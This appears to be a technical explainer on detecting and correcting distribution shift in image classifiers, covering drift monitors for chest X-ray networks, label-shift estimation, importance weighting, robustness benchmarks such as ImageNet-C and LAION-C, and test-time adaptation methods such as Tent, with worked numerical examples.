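Adding a change δ to the features leaves the scores exactly the same if Wδ = 0, where W is the weight matrix that converts features to scores. For example, if a score is the sum of two features, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other does not change it. When researchers made such changes to the features of two chest X-ray networks, a monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the scores for five diseases raised none. Both results were correct, because the features had changed and the diagnoses had not.

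On the 30 altered versions of the X-rays, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features was in directions that did not affect the five scores. This helps explain why a feature alarm is a weak sign of harm.

The researchers then tested which signals could predict how much harm an alteration would do when the predictor had not seen that type before. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The best signal was the size of the change in the average predicted probabilities. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always predicting the average harm of the other alterations. But for loss of AUC, the same signal did worse than always predicting the average, and the feature-based MMD did best.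 A monitor that predicts one kind of harm may therefore be useless for predicting another.

The alterations were artificial, and both networks were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 that the study plan required. Two further networks that met their own quality requirement gave the same result for the harmless changes, so the distinction between detectable and harmful shifts does not depend on weak models. The ranking of the signals is less certain. The study also tried a method by Amoukou and colleagues, in which a second model learns to predict the first one's errors. The second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, too little for a fair test of the method.

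Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, measure the shift itself and derive a limit on the harm. They define the size of a covariate shift by optimal transport, which is roughly the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the old images to turn them into the new ones. For concept shift, earlier definitions compare the correct labels of the same image before and after. These definitions break down when the new images include kinds that never occurred among the old ones, because there is then no old label to compare. Chen and Xia instead pair each old image with new images close to it and compare the labels within each pair. Their bound has the form

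new error ≤ old error + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift

"Error" here means the average loss. B depends on how much the loss changes with the correct label, and A depends on how much the loss changes with the network's output and how fast that output can change with the image. Because of adversarial examples, A can be very large for an ordinary deep network, and the bound may then be too loose to use. The concept-shift term also requires labels from the new distribution, so the method suits a developer who has already labelled a sample and wants to know what kind of shift occurred, rather than one who is still waiting for labels.

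### What the US regulator has asked

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on many of these problems in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, a request that created no new duties. The agency asked how manufacturers and hospitals measure performance after release and where they get the data. It also asked how they detect changes in a model's inputs and outputs, what prompts them to reassess a device, and what they do when performance declines.

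Kore and colleagues leave the number of images per test to each institution, which has to weigh sensitivity against speed, and they call for guidance on what staff should do after an alarm. Badea and colleagues suggest that the response depend on what has changed. If only the features have changed, staff should look for a new scanner or a change in how the hospital processes its images. If a signal linked to harm has changed, doctors may need to review the model's answers, or the hospital may need to recalibrate the model or return to an earlier version.

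## Correcting a model with unlabelled new images

A hospital that receives a drift alarm may wait weeks for radiologists to label new X-rays. Meanwhile, its staff can sometimes correct the model with the unlabelled images alone, but only if they assume what kind of shift has occurred. The simplest case is when a disease has become more common.

### Estimating a new disease rate

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and 10% of the patients in its training set were sick. It flags 13.5% of patients like those. One winter it flags 39%. If this is pure label shift, the disease looks the same as before, so the classifier still flags 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. With r for the new share of sick patients,

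0.39 = 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r)

and r = (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 40%.

The staff can then correct each patient's score. The odds of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray have risen sixfold, from 0.1/0.9 to 0.4/0.6. Label shift leaves the evidence in the X-ray unchanged, so the odds behind every score rise by the same factor. A score of 0.30 means odds of 0.43. Six times that is 2.57, or a probability of 0.72, so a patient who seemed probably healthy is probably sick. Nobody has to retrain the network, and the ranking of the patients stays the same.

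Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, generalise the first step to any number of classes. For each class i,

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

The left side is the share of new images that the network labels i, which anyone can count. The terms p(ŷ = i | y = j) are the shares of class j that the network labels i, and they form the confusion matrix, which the developer measures on the validation set. The new class frequencies q(y = j) are the unknowns, and there are as many equations as unknowns. The method can work even if the network is biased or badly calibrated, because the matrix includes its errors. But the training set must contain every class in the new images, and the network must be able to tell the classes apart.

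A weak classifier gives a very uncertain estimate. In the example, an estimate from 1,000 new patients has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the classifier flagged 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the divisor would shrink from 0.85 to 0.10 and the margin would grow to 31 points. Estimates for rare classes can come out negative, and Lipton and colleagues set these to zero. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards no change.

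### Using the scores instead of the labels

Counting flags treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes an older method that uses the scores themselves. It takes the training rate as its first estimate, corrects every score for the current estimate, and uses the average corrected score as the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

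Suppose the classifier above gives only two scores, both correct for the training distribution: 66.7% for flagged patients and 1.2% for the rest. If it flags 39% of the new patients, the average score across all of them is 26.7%. Correcting the scores for a rate of 26.7% changes them to 86.8% and 3.7%, which average 36.1%. The next two rounds give 38.9% and 39.7%, and the estimate settles at 40%, the same answer the earlier method gave. The two methods can disagree when a real network gives many different scores instead of two.

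Saerens and colleagues compared them on three medical datasets, which contain measurements rather than images. They trained small networks on 50 sick and 50 healthy patients and tested them on patients of whom 20% were sick. The results, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Estimated rate, iterative | Estimated rate, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, iterative | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true rate known |
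|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 79.1 |

Correction raised accuracy by eight or nine points for diabetes and liver disorders, but always answering "healthy" would have scored 80%, and the corrected networks scored less than that even with the true rate of disease. Accurate probabilities would have given at least 80%, so the networks' own probability estimates must have been poor, which is unsurprising after training on 100 patients.

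The iterative method therefore depends on calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling is not enough, because the average score for a class can still differ from the class's true share. It recommends calibration that also removes this bias. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the iterative method with such calibration has consistently beaten the confusion-matrix method, provided the classifier is reasonably accurate.

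Saerens and colleagues also considered applying the same procedure to images of brain tumour cells. A brain tumour can contain several types of cell, and their proportions may affect the patient's prognosis. A classifier trained on pure tumours could label a few hundred cells from a mixed one, and the procedure would then estimate the proportions.

Correcting a model when the data has not shifted can slightly reduce its accuracy. In one experiment on artificial data, it fell from 87.0% to 86.9%. Both groups therefore advise testing for a shift first.

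### When the disease also looks different

Now suppose 40% of patients are sick, but with a new strain that leaves fainter signs, so the classifier flags only 60% of them. It flags 27% of all patients, and the formula gives a sick rate of 26%. The same two figures result if the rate is still 10% but a new scanner has raised the false alarms from 5% to 20% of healthy patients. In both cases, the correction raises a score of 0.30 to 0.57. This increase is too small for the new strain, and there should be no increase for the new scanner.

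The developer can't detect the mistake from the number of flags, because almost any number is consistent with some disease rate. Lipton and colleagues propose a check that uses more of the information in each image. The developer weights each training image by the estimated new frequency of its class divided by the old frequency. Here, each image of a sick patient would count 2.6 times and each image of a healthy patient 0.82 times. If only the class frequencies have changed, every feature should have the same distribution in the weighted training images as in the new images, apart from sampling error.

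Images from a new scanner would probably fail this check, since no mixture of old X-rays has the same contrast or noise. Images of the new strain might pass it. If 40% of the new patients were sick, but 35% of those sick patients had X-rays that looked exactly like those of healthy patients and the rest looked like the old cases, a mixture with 26% sick would fit the new images perfectly. Only a laboratory test or other outside evidence would show the true rate.

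### Weighting the training images

The remedy for covariate shift is usually credited to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It gives every training image the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

so that a kind of image that has become three times as common counts three times as much. To see why this works, let L(x) be the model's expected loss on image x. It is the same in both distributions, because the probability of each label given x has not changed. Then

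expected new loss = Σ p_new(x) L(x) = Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · L(x)

The right side is an average over the training distribution, so the developer can estimate the loss on new images using old labelled ones. Minimising the weighted loss trains the model for the new distribution.

Suppose 90% of the training pictures show daylight and 10% show night, but the two will be equally common in use. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. If the average loss is 0.1 by day and 1.0 by night, the unweighted average is 0.19. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 × 1.0 = 0.55, which will be the model's average loss in use.

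If the training set had no night pictures, weighting could not help, because there would be none to weight. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) calls it a rather strong assumption that the training distribution covers everything in the new one. This assumption often fails for images. A developer can estimate the weights with a classifier that separates old images from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an old image an 80% chance of being new, that image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. But networks can tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so nearly every training image would get a weight close to zero.

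Even when the training set does contain the right images, large weights waste most of the data. A common measure of what remains is the effective number of examples:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 training pictures in the day-and-night example, this gives an effective number of 360. If only ten of the 1,000 showed night, each of those ten would need a weight of 50, the effective number would be about 40, and the result would depend heavily on those ten pictures. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers may prefer the biased unweighted model to an unbiased one with so much variance.

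### Networks that ignore the weights

Weighting the training images matters most when a model is too simple to fit them all, because the weights then determine which images it gets wrong. A large network can fit every training image regardless of the weights.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images, with importance weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

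Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test labels, on average, and networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine networks, which vary less than single networks. They still suggest that, by the end, the choice of weights mattered no more than the random seed.

This happens because the usual loss falls roughly as exp(−m) once the network classifies an image correctly, where m is the lead of the correct class's raw score over the other. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 256, or about 5.5. This is a big change when typical leads are 1 or 2. But a larger lead always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the leads, and a fixed 5.5 eventually makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding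 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' influence, presumably because it stops the leads from growing. Sagawa and colleagues also needed a strong penalty before group weights worked well on Waterbirds. But the weights' influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no rule for choosing that strength. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead changes the loss so that it falls as a power of m. If the loss falls as 1/m, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing m by 256, however large m is.

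An easier way to correct for label shift is to adjust the network's scores after training, as Saerens and colleagues do. The full method of Lipton and colleagues ends by retraining the network with weighted examples, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the benefit of such retraining faded as training went on. Adjusting the scores avoids this problem because it requires no retraining.

### Label shift and covariate shift together

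A hospital may get more pneumonia patients in the same winter that it opens a clinic for the elderly. Tasche analyses a family of shifts that covers such combinations, called factorizable joint shift. The new probability of an image and label equals the old one multiplied by two factors:

q(x, y) = h(x) · g(y) · p(x, y)

The shift is a label shift when h is constant and a covariate shift when g is constant. Every shift in the family is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

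Tasche warns that unlabelled images don't determine the two factors. For the classifier that flags 39% of patients, the disease rate is 40% under label shift. Under covariate shift, the original scores are still correct, so the rate is their average, 26.7%. A mixed shift that multiplies the odds of disease by 3 gives 35.5%, and one that multiplies them by 20 gives about 50%. In each case h(x) can be chosen to make the flagged share 39%, so all four explanations fit the images equally well.

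One outside fact, such as the disease rate, can determine the odds multiplier. If laboratory tests on a random sample of patients put the rate at 35.5%, the multiplier must be 3, and the hospital can correct every score accordingly. This still assumes that the shift belongs to the family. The new strain with fainter signs falls outside it if the strain makes some sick patients look healthy without changing how healthy patients look.

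### Photographs with blur, noise or fog

Developers have also tried to correct networks for changes in image quality. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's held-out photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They change how the photographs look but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift.

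*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures but averages 18.2% on pictures corrupted at the highest strength. It gets 59.1% of the brightened pictures right, but only 2.6% of those with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

The most direct remedy is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps when the training and test images are altered in the same ways. They fine-tuned a large vision network on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with six artificial distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of small photographs, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

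This was a check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. Li and colleagues do not recommend it for making networks robust, and suspect that the network learned cues peculiar to the distortions. They cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues that found that augmentations meant to give general robustness worked on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. Training on distortions is also limited because no training set can cover every combination of weather, lens and compression.

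### Web-trained models and LAION-C

Models trained on web pictures have in effect already had this kind of augmentation. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found noisy, blurred and foggy ones. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it was trained on similar pictures.

They built LAION-C with distortions that should be rare even on the web. Besides the mosaics and vertical lines, they used shifted and recoloured strips, overlaid geometric shapes, pasted stickers, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion comes at five strengths, and the network has to choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" or "boat". Measured with the features of a CLIP model, LAION-C is much further from the web pictures than ImageNet-C is, with a distance of about 70 compared with 40. LAION-C is also harder, but this is weaker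 evidence that it is unfamiliar, because a picture covered in stickers would be hard for anyone to recognise.

Nineteen students classified the same kinds of pictures in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The best of the 58 vision models matched or beat the best student on most distortions, and did far better on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. Students beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models also tended to misclassify different pictures from the students, so their accuracy doesn't mean they recognise objects the way people do.

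### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

When a network does meet unfamiliar corruption, a developer can adjust it during use. The cheapest adjustment concerns batch normalisation, a step inside many convolutional networks that puts every feature on a common scale:

output = γ · (a − m) / s + β

Here a is the value of the feature, m and s are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters that the network learned. During training, the network computes m and s from the current batch of images. Once deployed, it normally uses averages stored from training.

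Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the training images. Normalization then turns a value of 14 into 1, before the layer applies γ and β. Suppose also that fog halves the contrast and adds brightness, so that every value a becomes 0.5a + 8. The value of 14 becomes 15, which is normalized to 1.25 with the stored statistics. The average value of 10 becomes 13, which is normalized to 0.75 instead of 0. Among the foggy images, the feature has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalizing with these new statistics turns 15 into 1 and 13 into 0, just as in clear weather.

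The method needs no labels and almost no extra time. It can undo a change that shifts and rescales a feature, but it can't restore detail that fog or blur has removed.

### Minimising entropy during use

Tent, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, also adjusts γ and β. It has no correct labels from which to compute the usual loss, so it minimises the entropy of the network's own predictions:

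H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. With two classes, H is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 10%, and 0.06 at 99% and 1%. After each batch, Tent changes γ and β slightly in the direction that makes the predictions more confident. The idea is that a network is usually right when it is confident, so changes that make it confident on foggy pictures should also make it more accurate.

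Sreeram and colleagues tested several such methods on ImageNet-C at the highest strength. These are some of the accuracies of ResNet-50, in percent, when the methods had unlimited time:

| Method | Impulse noise | Brightness | Defocus blur | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.6 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 18.2 |
| New statistics only | 16.7 | 65.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 31.7 |
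| Tent | 31.3 | 67.5 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 42.9 |
| CMF (2024) | 39.3 | 68.0 | 34.9 | 47.2 | 49.1 |

Updating the statistics alone closed almost a quarter of the gap to 76.1%, although it made results on defocus blur slightly worse. CMF, a later method that also updates parameters during use, closed a little over half of the gap.

### Small batches, one-class streams and confident errors

Those tests used batches of 64 images in random order, which suits the methods. The mean of a feature over 64 independent images typically differs from the true mean by an eighth of a standard deviation, and the mean over four images by half a standard deviation. With a single image, the network can still average over positions in the picture, but subtracting that average removes much of what distinguishes the picture from others.

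Random order matters as much as batch size. Suppose a feature averages 3 for cats and 1 for dogs, so its mean is 2 when both are equally common. Subtracting that mean leaves the average cat at 1. In a batch that contains only cats, the mean is 3, so subtracting it leaves the average cat at 0 and removes the evidence that these are cats. A camera trap that takes a burst of pictures of one animal produces such batches. The method fails here because it treats every change in a feature's mean as an effect of the camera. The correction for disease rates has the opposite weakness, since it treats every change in the flagged share as a change in the patients and fails when the camera caused it.

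Entropy minimisation can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If a network with two classes gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat, the method pushes that probability up whether or not the image shows a cat. It does nothing to stop the network from giving every image the same label with complete confidence, because such predictions have the lowest possible entropy. It also cannot correct a confident error, because the entropy of that prediction is already close to zero.

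*MIRA* (2026) found signs of this overconfidence on ImageNet-C. With unlimited time for updates, Tent's average confidence was 52.0%, while its accuracy was 42.7%. In a second test, images arrived at a fixed rate, so Tent had time for fewer updates, and the gap shrank from nine points to between five and six. This fits the idea that the updates cause the overconfidence, though the two tests also differed in accuracy. With unlimited time, *MIRA*'s own correction raised Tent's accuracy to 45.0% and narrowed the gap to five points.

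Developers can avoid depending on batches by using networks that normalise each image separately. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses such networks to test adaptation with one image at a time, changing class frequencies and mixed corruptions. Normalising images separately prevents other images from affecting the statistics, but entropy minimisation can still push the model towards predicting a single label when the stream contains only one class.

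### Adaptation under time limits

The extra computation can cancel the benefit. On Sreeram and colleagues' graphics card, ResNet-50 took 39 milliseconds to classify a batch without adjustment and 97 with Tent. They simulated a stream that delivered batches as fast as the unadjusted network could process them, and counted every skipped image as a failure. With Tent, the network classified only 41% of the batches and got 16.6% of all images right, compared with 18.2% for the unadjusted network. Recomputing the statistics took 41 milliseconds per batch and got 30.8% right.

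Tent did much better in *MIRA*'s fixed-rate test, where its accuracy fell only to 39.0%. In that kind of test, a slow method can't adapt to every image, but the images it skips are still classified. Classifying them requires running a second copy of the network at the same time, which a small device may not have room for.

Stopping adaptation early was worse still. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation per corruption and then froze the network, Tent had adapted to only about 18 batches. It scored 0.1% on the rest, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the normalisation statistics the network had been accumulating from the new images, which were not yet reliable. One method that normalised with the training statistics instead scored 32.2% after freezing.

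No method was best in every test. CMF came first on ten of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited, but under time limits it came first in only 29 of 240 tests and did worse than no adjustment in 79 of the 240. A developer therefore has to test a method on the hardware and at the speed that the application will use.

These experiments reset the network before each new corruption, but the images from a camera in use don't come divided by type of corruption. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adapting, objects that researchers still rely mostly on artificial corruptions. Real conditions can change gradually, abruptly or in cycles, as the seasons do. Most evaluations cover a few dozen shifts at most, so there is little evidence on whether a network that adjusts itself for years stays accurate.
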